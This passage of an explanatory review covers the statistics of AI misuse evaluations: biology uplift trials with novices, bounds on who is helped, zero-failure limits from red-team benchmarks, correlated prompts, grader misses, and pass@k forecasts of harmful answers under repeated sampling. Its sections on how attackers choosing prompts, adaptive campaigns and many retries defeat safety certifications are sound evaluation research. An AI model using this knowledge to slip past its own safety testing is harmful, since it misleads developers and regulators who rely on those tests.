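Groups this small can reveal little about unusual participants. In a review of Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR encouraged the company to scale up its human-run evaluations. It also noted that Anthropic already treats several models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The company is now asking whether these models can substitute for expert researchers or speed up their work, which only trials with experts can test directly.

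### How often the models gave wrong advice

One explanation for Active Site's result is that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text cannot convey. Another is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute, published an analysis of participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. It supports the second explanation for at least one task, the only one in which the AI group did not do better. Participants had to choose materials and a method before doing anything by hand, and a chatbot should be useful for those choices.

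In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right. Of the 60, 27 used the wrong materials in their last attempts and another four used an unsuitable method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41%. That is nearly double the 21% (12 of 56) that the original coding implied.

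If all 60 had made the right choices and 41% of them had then finished, the AI group's success rate on this task would have been about 25 out of 77, or 32%, instead of the 16% observed. That estimate is probably too high, since people who spotted or avoided the models' mistakes may also have been better with their hands. Still, it suggests that wrong advice could account for much of the missing uplift on this task.

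Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better. A trial with the newer models might therefore find more uplift, but better answers to old prompts may not lead to more people finishing the work.

A trial's result applies to the models its participants used, and developers replace models faster than researchers can run trials. Four new frontier models were released while this trial was under way, according to one of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. The author proposes running large trials about every six months and using cheaper benchmarks for the models released in between. This plan only makes sense if a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model that anyone can download.

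Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores, and running a new trial only as a spot check or when the forecast looks worrying. There are not yet enough comparable trials to fit this regression reliably. The relationship between scores and uplift may also not be stable, because the models that helped Active Site's novices so little had done very well on biology benchmarks.

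### Large gains inside a small mean

Suppose 1,000 people try a difficult task. Twenty are skilled users, and access to AI raises their chance of success by 30 percentage points. The other 980 are sometimes misled by wrong answers, so their chance falls by 0.6 points. The average effect is

(20 × 30 − 980 × 0.6) / 1,000 = (600 − 588) / 1,000 = 0.012 percentage points.

If about 5% succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 70 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an average effect that small. Yet AI has given 20 people a large advantage. A trial the size of Active Site's, drawing people at random from this population, would include, on average, only one or two skilled users among the 77 people with AI. About 21% of such trials would include none.

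The randomization is sound and the trial estimates the average correctly, but anyone worried about the 20 users needs a different figure from the average of 0.012 points.

### What two completion rates leave open

Active Site's completion rates do not measure how many people AI helped. Each participant belongs to one of four types: those who would finish with or without AI, only with it, only without it, or not at all. Nobody can tell for certain which type a participant is, because each person worked under only one condition.

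Let p₁ be the completion rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it. If b is the share who would finish either way, then the share who would finish only with AI is h = p₁ − b, and the share who would finish only without it is d = p₀ − b. The average effect is h − d = p₁ − p₀. The trial estimates that difference, but b is unknown, so h and d could both be large or both be small.

There are limits on b, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. It cannot exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₀, and it cannot be less than 0 or less than p₁ + p₀ − 1. With p₁ = 5.2% and p₀ = 6.6%, b must lie between 0 and 5.2%. The two extremes look like this:

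| Type of participant | Most overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes either way | 5.2% | 0% |
| Finishes only with AI | 0% | 5.2% |
| Finishes only without AI | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Never finishes | 93.4% | 88.2% |

So the share of people who can do the work only with AI could be anywhere from 0 to 5.2%. The average effect is −1.4 points in both columns, and a trial would produce the same completion rates. Recruiting more people would help estimate p₁ and p₀ more precisely but would not show which column is closer to the truth.

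These bounds treat the observed rates as exact, but four successes in 77 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11.5%, the upper 95% confidence limit. The share who finish only with AI, h, cannot be larger than the share who finish with AI, so 11.5% is also an upper confidence limit on h. A trial with a null result can therefore still provide a useful upper limit, which here applies to people like the participants, using mid-2025 models for eight weeks.

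A positive average leaves the same kind of uncertainty. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. AI could have turned failure into success for as few as 13.5% of people or as many as 44.7%. If it did so for 44.7%, it also made 31.2% fail who would otherwise have succeeded.

The transcripts contain plenty of wrong advice, some of which could have misled people who would have found the right answer online. This gives researchers reason to doubt that AI never hinders anyone. Assuming so would narrow the range, because d would be zero and h would equal the average effect.

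A better way is to split participants by something measured before the trial. Suppose half of them are science students, and everyone who finishes with AI is a science student while everyone who finishes without AI is not. Then no science student could have finished without AI, so b is zero in both halves and h is exactly 5.2%. If all the finishers, with or without AI, were science students, the split would add no information.

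Testing the same people with and without AI, as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists, also gives some information about individuals. This works for separate questions, but would be much harder for a skill that takes weeks to learn, because a participant who learns it with AI cannot unlearn it before being tested without AI.

### Recruiting abler participants

If researchers know who the 20 skilled users are, the simplest remedy is to recruit people like them. Suppose such people succeed 10% of the time without AI and 40% with it. A trial with about 40 in each group would then have a 95% chance of detecting the effect.

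SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives a reason to do this for biological weapons. It predicts that the first offenders will probably be people who were almost capable already and got a little extra help, rather than complete novices. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so its trial provides little evidence about that group. SecureBio also warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when the design could not detect the risk.

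More capable participants are harder to study. According to the METR post, experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is original research instead of an established procedure. The work also needs closer oversight, because a successful participant might produce something dangerous. Anthropic's trials avoid this last problem by having biologists write plans instead of carrying them out, but the trials therefore don't show whether the plans would work.

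Skill at using AI matters as well as skill with biology. In Active Site's AI group, some people used almost no AI and others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) with the models, while 40% never uploaded an image. The METR post argues that a trial like this measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. With more practice, participants might get more help from the models, though heavier users in the trial were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. That comparison was not randomized, and people may have used the models most when they were struggling.

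### Comparing the best performers

When a task produces a score, researchers can compare the top scores of the groups with and without AI, as well as the means. A quantile effect is the difference between the two groups at the same percentile, such as the 90th percentile with AI minus the 90th percentile without it. Suppose five people without AI score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and five with AI score 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90. Both means are 40, but the top score is 30 points higher with AI.

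Randomization identifies quantile effects because it identifies the full distribution of scores under each condition. It does not show that anyone gained 30 points, because the person who scored 90 with AI might have scored 60 without it, or 20. This matters less for misuse than in medicine, since a developer mostly wants to know whether someone can reach a dangerous level, not how much that person improved.

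Quantiles are little help when the outcome is either success or failure. In Active Site's trial, the 90th-percentile result was a failure in both groups. Estimating quantiles also requires many participants. A random sample of twelve people has only a 46% chance of including anyone from the top 5% of the population.

Anthropic's virology trial shows that the average result can improve while the best result stays the same. Plans made with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical errors and those made with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, but the best plan in each group had two critical errors. Mythos Preview may have helped weaker participants more than the strongest ones, or groups of ten and twelve may be too small to show an improvement in the best plans.

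### Looking for differences between subgroups

Hong and colleagues also checked whether AI helped some participants more than others, but only on the cell-growing task, because too few people finished the harder tasks. They found no evidence that uplift depended on reasoning ability, biology experience or previous chatbot use.

Such tests need far more people than the main comparison. If researchers split a trial in half, each half's estimate has twice the variance of the overall estimate. The difference between the two halves has four times the variance, so its standard error is twice as large. If a trial needs 150 people to detect the overall effect, it would need 600 to detect a difference that large between the halves. A smaller subgroup, like the 20 in 1,000, requires even more.

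The participants were also too alike in experience for a subgroup analysis to show much about how AI affects experienced people. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or less.

Running more subgroup tests raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 23% with five independent tests at the usual 5% level. Researchers normally correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test, which makes real differences easier to miss. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend reporting results with and without the correction, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. That seems right for deciding what to investigate next, but a developer that added safeguards after every uncorrected positive result would often be responding to noise.

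### Ruling out an uplift that matters

A very small trial will nearly always produce a result that is not statistically significant, so such a result does not show that AI has no effect. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests instead, in which researchers first decide how large an effect would matter and then test whether the data exclude effects that large. The full procedure uses two one-sided tests, one for each direction, but for dangerous uplift only the upper one matters much.

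If the smallest uplift of concern is fivefold, as in Vaccaro and colleagues' example, Active Site's trial rules out an increase that large in the average completion rate, because its confidence interval for the risk ratio ends at 2.62. The trial does not rule out a twofold increase, which could also be too much. The smallest uplift of concern therefore has to be chosen before the result can be called reassuring, ideally before anyone sees the data.

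The choice also determines how many people a trial needs. Vaccaro and colleagues propose at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift of concern. With a one-sided test at the 5% level, a standard approximation gives these figures:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 33% | Fivefold | about 45 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | Twofold | about 440 |
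| 1% | 5% | Fivefold | about 390 |
| 1% | 2% | Twofold | about 3,200 |

Active Site's trial was large enough for the first row and much too small for the others. The rarer success is without AI, the more people a trial needs, and success at the most dangerous tasks should be very rare. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers studying uplift should stop aiming for statistical significance and focus on recording in detail how people succeed and fail. Detailed records are valuable, as the transcript analysis showed, but a study of ten people cannot establish that an effect is small.

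Equivalence tests and larger samples only improve the estimate of the average. In the population of 1,000, a big enough trial would confirm that average uplift is close to zero and pass any reasonable equivalence test, even though the 20 skilled users gained 30 points. An equivalence test can protect against missing their uplift only if researchers apply it to the skilled users separately.

### When the average is the right figure

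For some decisions, the average is more useful than the maximum. Suppose person i attempts an attack with probability aᵢ and, if they do, succeeds with probability pᵢ. The expected number of successful attacks is the sum of aᵢpᵢ over everyone. If people act independently and all these probabilities are small, the chance of at least one successful attack nearly equals this sum. So even someone who cares only about preventing a single catastrophe should want to know the average chance of success, weighted by how likely each person is to try.

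If everyone in the population of 1,000 tries, AI adds 6 expected successes among the 20 skilled users and removes 5.88 among the other 980. If everyone has a 1% chance of trying, AI adds 0.0012 expected successes. If only the skilled users have a 1% chance and nobody else tries, it adds 0.06, 50 times as many. The unweighted mean from a trial suits the first of these two cases, where everyone is equally likely to try. Most trials recruit whoever is willing and eligible. Nobody knows the true weights for terrorists, so a developer has to guess them from a threat scenario.

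A capability ceiling can overstate the danger if ordinary users cannot reach it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using the models often did worse than the models alone. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that getting a model's best scientific performance still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and that performance drops quickly when users steer it badly. A developer that assumed every user could match its own best result would greatly overestimate the number of successful attacks.

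The gap between the ceiling and the average user can close, because the weights and probabilities in the sum can change. One skilled person can share a working method with many others, and outside developers can build tools that make a model easier to use. Newer models also need less skill from the user if, as Rodriguez and colleagues report, they cope better with poor prompts. In an exercise with Mythos 5, pairs of biologists worked for two days on a plant disease problem. Teams of generalists did better overall than teams of specialists in that field, and graders estimated that the teams' output was equivalent to 40 to 95 working days.

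## What a test with no observed failures can show

A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a serious complication may be very good or may have been lucky. The same uncertainty applies when an evaluator sends a model 520 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. In both cases, an observed failure rate of zero does not show that the true rate is zero, but the data can still provide an upper confidence limit on it.

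### The rule of three

Statisticians call each patient or prompt a trial, a narrower sense than in "clinical trial". If every trial has the same probability p of producing the event, and the trials are independent, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit is the value of p that would make a null result only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Thirty operations without a complication give an upper limit of about 10% on the complication rate.

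Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors' attention in 1983, in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Medical writers had discussed it as early as 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read about a complication rate of zero.

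The rule approximates an exact upper limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Their limit is the event rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing the observed number of events or fewer. When no events are observed, the limit is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which Scholz (2007) derives in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals*.

| Trials without an event | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
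| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 520 | 0.577% | 0.574% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.0998% |

One event in 520 trials would raise the exact one-sided 95% upper limit from 0.57% to about 0.91%. With no events in 520 trials, the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is 0.71%, so evaluators should say which kind they are reporting.

The calculation rests on four assumptions, which a well-run drug trial comes fairly close to meeting:

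- The trials are independent. One patient's reaction usually has no effect on another's.
- The rate is fixed. Everyone takes the same drug at the planned dose.
- The sample comes from the population of interest. Researchers recruit people with the disease the drug is meant to treat.
- Researchers detect the event when it happens. They examine patients on a schedule and ask about side effects.

### From 520 prompts to 1,000 attempts

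AdvBench is a public set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if a model gives no harmful output to any of them, the upper 95% limit on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about one in 174 prompts.

That may sound low, but an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate equals the limit, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is

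(1 − 0.00574)^1,000 = 0.05^(1,000/520) = 0.3%,

so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 99.7%. Bringing that chance below 5% would require a limit of about 0.005% per attempt, and therefore 1,000 × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or about 58,400 trials without a harmful output. Evaluators need roughly 58 clean trials for every attempt they expect attackers to make.

The 99.7% is a worst case, because it uses the highest rate the confidence limit allows. A forecast would also need a prior, a judgment of how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1,000/1,521, or 66%. With the Jeffreys prior, another common default, it is about 42%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that supposedly neutral priors can produce conflicting results in this way, and that cautious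 upper limits can backfire when people use them to make further predictions. It recommends basing the prior on the available evidence, which for a new model might include results from earlier models.

### How often a dangerous model passes

Kaur also calculates how often a model with a given harm rate would produce no harmful outputs in a test, and calls this false certification. The formula is again (1 − p)^n. The largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review has 2,100 items.

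| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Evaluators need 299 prompts to keep the chance of falsely certifying a model below 5% if its harm rate is 1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. Comparing two models is harder than ruling out a high rate in one. Kaur estimates that evaluators would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

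The table shows the chance that a dangerous model passes, not the chance that a model which has passed is dangerous. For the latter, Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of p and a harm rate half as high. A null result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n.

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this factor is 0.07, so someone who began by giving the higher rate a probability of 50% would lower it to about 7%. With p = 0.1%, the factor is 0.77, and the probability falls only to 44%.

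Kaur uses this formula to find the rate of harm below which no feasible benchmark is informative. If an informative result has to halve the odds, and evaluators can run at most 100,000 prompts, the boundary is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For rarer harms, even 100,000 prompts without a failure are weak evidence. The boundary would fall to about one in 7 million if evaluators could run 10 million short prompts, and rise to about one in 720 if they could run only 1,000 long tasks for an AI agent. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk falls below the boundary, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

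Halving the odds is also a modest standard. A regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should want the odds cut to one in 100. By Kaur's figures, that takes 915 prompts if the harm rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur finds that a null result is sometimes stronger evidence than a single harmful output. The table below assumes that two harm rates are equally likely before testing and gives the odds on the higher one after 520 prompts.

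| Rates compared | After no harmful outputs | After one harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 0.133%, and the null result is stronger above that. Kaur's main example uses a higher rate of 1%, where the null result provides 1.4 times as much evidence, measured in bits. But in that example a single harmful output is also reassuring, because the model should have produced about five if its rate were 1% and two or three if it were 0.5%. A single harmful output is evidence for the higher rate, but weaker evidence than the null result, only when the higher rate is between 0.133% and 0.267%, as in the second row.

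These comparisons concern how often a model does something harmful. One reproducible example is enough to show that the model can do it at all, but finding no examples is almost no evidence against a very rare success.

### Testing against a threshold and stopping early

Developers often want to show that a success rate is below a threshold, p₀, chosen in advance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat this as a one-sided test. The evaluator assumes that the rate is at least p₀ and rejects that assumption only if the results would be very unlikely under it. After n attempts with no successes, the p-value is (1 − p₀)^n, a formula also given in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). With a threshold of 1%, the p-value drops below 5% at 299 attempts. The exact upper confidence limit falls below 1% at the same point because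 both come from the same equation.

A test that allows no successes will often fail models whose true success rate is well below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts. Allowing up to two successes raises that model's chance of passing from 74% to 97%, but the test then requires 628 attempts.

A sequential test can reduce the number of attempts because the evaluator checks the results after each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base theirs on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator keeps a running ratio of the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 0.1% to their probability if it is 1%. Each failed attempt multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. The evaluator could accept the lower rate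 when the ratio reaches 20 and the higher one when it falls to 1/20. A model that never succeeds then passes after 332 attempts. One with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 420 attempts on average, a third fewer than 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40% when the capability is truly absent.

A sequential test that keeps its error rate at 5% cannot clear a model at the 1% threshold until the model has failed at least 299 attempts. This is because a model with a success rate of exactly 1% has a more than 5% chance of failing 298 times in a row.

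Evaluators who plan a fixed number of attempts and then add more when they dislike the result lose the 5% guarantee. The running ratio avoids this problem because it is an e-value, a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter when the evaluator stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that evaluators using e-values can also choose each new test based on earlier results.

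Testing several capabilities, like testing several subgroups, requires stronger evidence from each test. If a model exceeds the threshold on ten capabilities, independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi work out two corrections for this. One of them, the Bonferroni correction, would test each capability at the 0.5% level, which raises the requirement from 299 failed attempts per capability to 528. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability had too few attempts to support the accompanying policy claims.

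### Related prompts

Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and produce many variants of each. If the model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others, so the extra variants add less information than new templates would.

Survey statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to measure how much information is lost when results are correlated. Here m is the number of variants per prompt template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If AdvBench's 520 prompts were ten variants each of 52 templates, a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 and an effective sample size of 520/1.9, or about 274 prompts.

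Kaur recommends against simply putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which applies to whole numbers of independent trials. A beta-binomial model, which lets each template have its own harm rate, deals with the correlation directly. The two methods give these upper limits after a null result:

| Correlation | Effective sample | Limit from effective sample | Limit from beta-binomial model |
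|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.57% | 0.57% |
| 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.74 | 68 | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The 0.74 comes from a real benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems generated from templates, on which Qiu (2026) tested a small model in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

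Correlations vary widely between tests. Qiu found a median of about 0.03 among coding tasks from the same software repository. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, questions based on the same rule had a correlation of about 0.9, so thousands of questions were equivalent to about 130 independent ones.

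None of these studies measured harmful outputs. An evaluator who observes no failures cannot estimate the correlation from that test, because every prompt had the same outcome. Qiu estimated it from a separate pilot sample or, for the coding tasks, from other systems' published results. An evaluator could estimate it from the results of an older model that sometimes fails the test.

Repeated answers to one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not publish how many were harmful. Readers can calculate a confidence interval for the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer (0.33% to 3.09%), but not the rate of harmful answers that a user would experience.

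### Events that evaluators miss

A null result means evaluators detected no events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed its patients. A six-month trial would miss liver damage that a drug causes only after a year.

If a grader catches a share s of harmful outputs, the confidence limit applies to the rate of detected harm, s × p. The limit on p is therefore 1/s times as high. With 520 prompts and a grader that misses half of all harmful outputs, the limit rises from 0.57% to 1.15%.

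Developers often use another AI model as the grader, and running it several times on the same answer may not help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by the same model carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. A grader that misses a harmful answer once will probably miss it again. Testing the grader on answers that experts know to be harmful would show how many of them it misses.

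### Attackers choose their prompts

If evaluators draw the 520 prompts at random from a large pool, the limit applies to the pool's average failure rate, even if some prompts are riskier than others. That average is useful for estimating the risk from people who also pick prompts at random, but attackers look for prompts that work, so they may succeed more often.

In a pool of 1,000 prompts where one always produces a harmful output and the others never do, the average rate is 0.1%, well under the 0.57% limit. Evaluators who draw 520 prompts at random, with replacement, have a 59% chance of never drawing the harmful one. An attacker who has found that prompt succeeds every time. Evaluators can try to forecast the worst prompt from a sample, but they need more information than a count of zero failures.

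Kaur points out that a null result on one distribution of prompts sets no limit on the harm rate under another unless something links the two, such as an assumption about how much they differ. If attackers are never more than ten times as likely as the evaluators to pick any given prompt, their average success rate is at most ten times as high, so the limit rises from 0.57% to 5.7%. In the pool of 1,000, the attacker is 1,000 times as likely to pick the dangerous prompt, so the limit rises above 100% and is useless.

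Public benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use either. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of textual similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. This does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks.

*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and recommends calculating uncertainty separately for each. For a null result, asking the same 520 questions again would reduce uncertainty about those questions but provide little information about others.

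In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove a related result about worst cases. Random tests can estimate a model's average performance on a fixed distribution without assumptions about how the model works. But evaluators generally need to know something about the model's structure to certify that it never fails, or fails on only a few inputs.

Their proof concerns a program that either works on every input or fails on one block of consecutive inputs at an unknown position. With about a million possible inputs and a block of 1,001, an evaluator who runs 261 tests has at most a 25% chance of hitting the block. Otherwise, the faulty program passes every test. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer is correct until a test hits the block.

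The proof covers simple logical circuits, and Wu and colleagues expect but do not prove that similar results hold for neural networks. They note that testing works well for some kinds of program, such as parity functions, which report whether the number of ones in certain positions of the input is odd or even. A wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random tests will almost certainly expose it. Nobody has shown that the effects of dangerous abilities in AI models are spread so evenly across inputs.

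### An adaptive campaign is one trial

Skilled testers study each reply and adjust the next prompt, rather than drawing prompts at random. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts in this way has run one trial, not 100, because each prompt depends on the earlier ones. To run a second independent trial, the developer has to start again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information.

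Suppose five experts each send 100 prompts and none succeeds. If evaluators treat the prompts as 500 independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.6% per prompt. If they instead count each expert's 100 prompts as one campaign, the limit is 45% per campaign. They would need 29 unsuccessful campaigns to bring that limit below 10%.

A failed campaign by an expert may still be far better evidence than a failed prompt from a list, since the expert might succeed nearly every time against a dangerous model. Kaur's proposed way to measure this requires testing the same procedure on a model known to be dangerous.

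Campaigns are also a natural unit for estimating an attacker cap. If the 100 contractors in Redwood Research's example work independently and all fail, the upper limit is 2.95% per contractor. If ten attackers of the same ability work separately, the chance that at least one succeeds could then be as high as 26%. The developer can lower this figure by hiring more contractors or better ones. Contractors who share ideas may be more effective, but they no longer count as 100 independent trials.

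### A new method starts a new count

A confidence limit applies to future operation "under the same set of conditions", as Scholz puts it. A new attack method changes those conditions. When someone publishes one, evaluators have no trials with it, and they need another 299 without a success to get its limit below 1%.

Even a few people using the new method can push the overall success rate above the old limit. In the example with ten elicitation methods, the limit for plain requests was 0.1%. If 1% of attempts use the purpose-built software, which works 40% of the time, and the rest are plain requests that never work, the overall success rate is 0.4%, four times that limit.

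Fine-tuning a model, giving it new tools or changing its safety filters can also alter the harm rate, so results from the earlier version no longer count toward the limit. Developers can reuse those results only if they have reason to believe the change didn't affect that rate.

### What evaluators can claim

If a grader marks none of a model's outputs on 520 independent prompts as harmful, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the grader would mark the model's outputs as harmful on fewer than 0.57% of prompts drawn in the same way. This bound applies only to the model version, settings, grader and prompt distribution used in the test.

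An upper bound on the failure rate is most useful for predicting accidental harm in ordinary use. If evaluators pick 3,000 conversations at random from a chatbot's normal traffic, check them reliably, and find none harmful, they can expect no more than about 1,000 harmful conversations in the next million, provided the model and its users stay much the same. A drug regulator makes the same kind of inference from trial participants to future patients.

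For deliberate misuse, the strength of the claim depends on how common the harm would be if the model were unsafe. If a laboratory is testing for a 1% harm rate and sees no failures in 520 prompts, Kaur would let it claim a tenfold shift in the odds toward safety. If it is testing for a 0.01% rate, Kaur would let it claim only an upper limit of one in 174 on the harm rate.

Kaur asks developers to publish the number of trials, what counts as a trial, the number of harmful outputs, the correlation between related prompts and the confidence limit. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents reported how the results were correlated.

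## Estimating the best result from many attempts

An attacker who can try a thousand times cares more about the chance that at least one attempt works than about the success rate of a single attempt. Evaluators can calculate that chance, and can sometimes forecast it for more attempts than they can run, provided the later attempts resemble the earlier ones.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

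If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is 1%, pass@k is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.996% for 1,000.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used this measure to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing software, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. Given the 28.8% rate, the formula would have predicted almost exactly 100% for 100 attempts.

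The prediction fails because the formula applies to one task, while 28.8% is an average over easy and hard ones. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time at half the tasks in a test and 0.01% of the time at the other half. The average is about 5%, so the formula gives a pass@100 of 99.4%. But the model will solve nearly all the easier tasks within 100 attempts and only 1% of the harder ones, so the true figure is 50.5%. Averaging first never underestimates pass@100, because a task's pass@100 rises more slowly as its single-attempt success rate increases, and higher rates on easy tasks therefore can't make up for low rates on hard ones. Evaluators should apply the formula to each task and then average the results.

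The 99.4% figure is correct for an attacker who picks a new random target for each attempt and doesn't care which one they break into. An attacker who must break into one particular system will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts if it is one of the easier targets, and almost certainly fail otherwise.

Evaluators also have to estimate p for each task, and using the observed success rate gives too low an answer on average. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, count the successes c, and calculate

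1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With one success in ten attempts, half of all groups of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. The observed rate of 10% would have given 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

### Forecasting more attempts than evaluators can make

Evaluators who have made only 100 attempts cannot use this estimator to predict the result of 10,000. To make such predictions, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, to the success rates across tasks. They also make most of their attempts on the hardest tasks, because the easy ones contribute little to a forecast for many attempts. Their forecasts were more accurate than those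 from earlier methods when checked against data with 10,000 attempts per task. One of the earlier methods sometimes predicted that a model would solve more than 100% of the tasks.

If success rates follow a beta distribution, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α) when k is large. If α is 1, ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share by 90%. If α is 0.3, they only halve it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how many tasks have success rates near zero, the rates evaluators know least about. A beta distribution also assumes that no task has a success rate of exactly zero, which implies that the model will eventually solve every task.

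A safety test can give a very different result when each question is asked many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five models without disguising them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once. After 10,000 answers to each question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference that would not have shown up with one answer per question.

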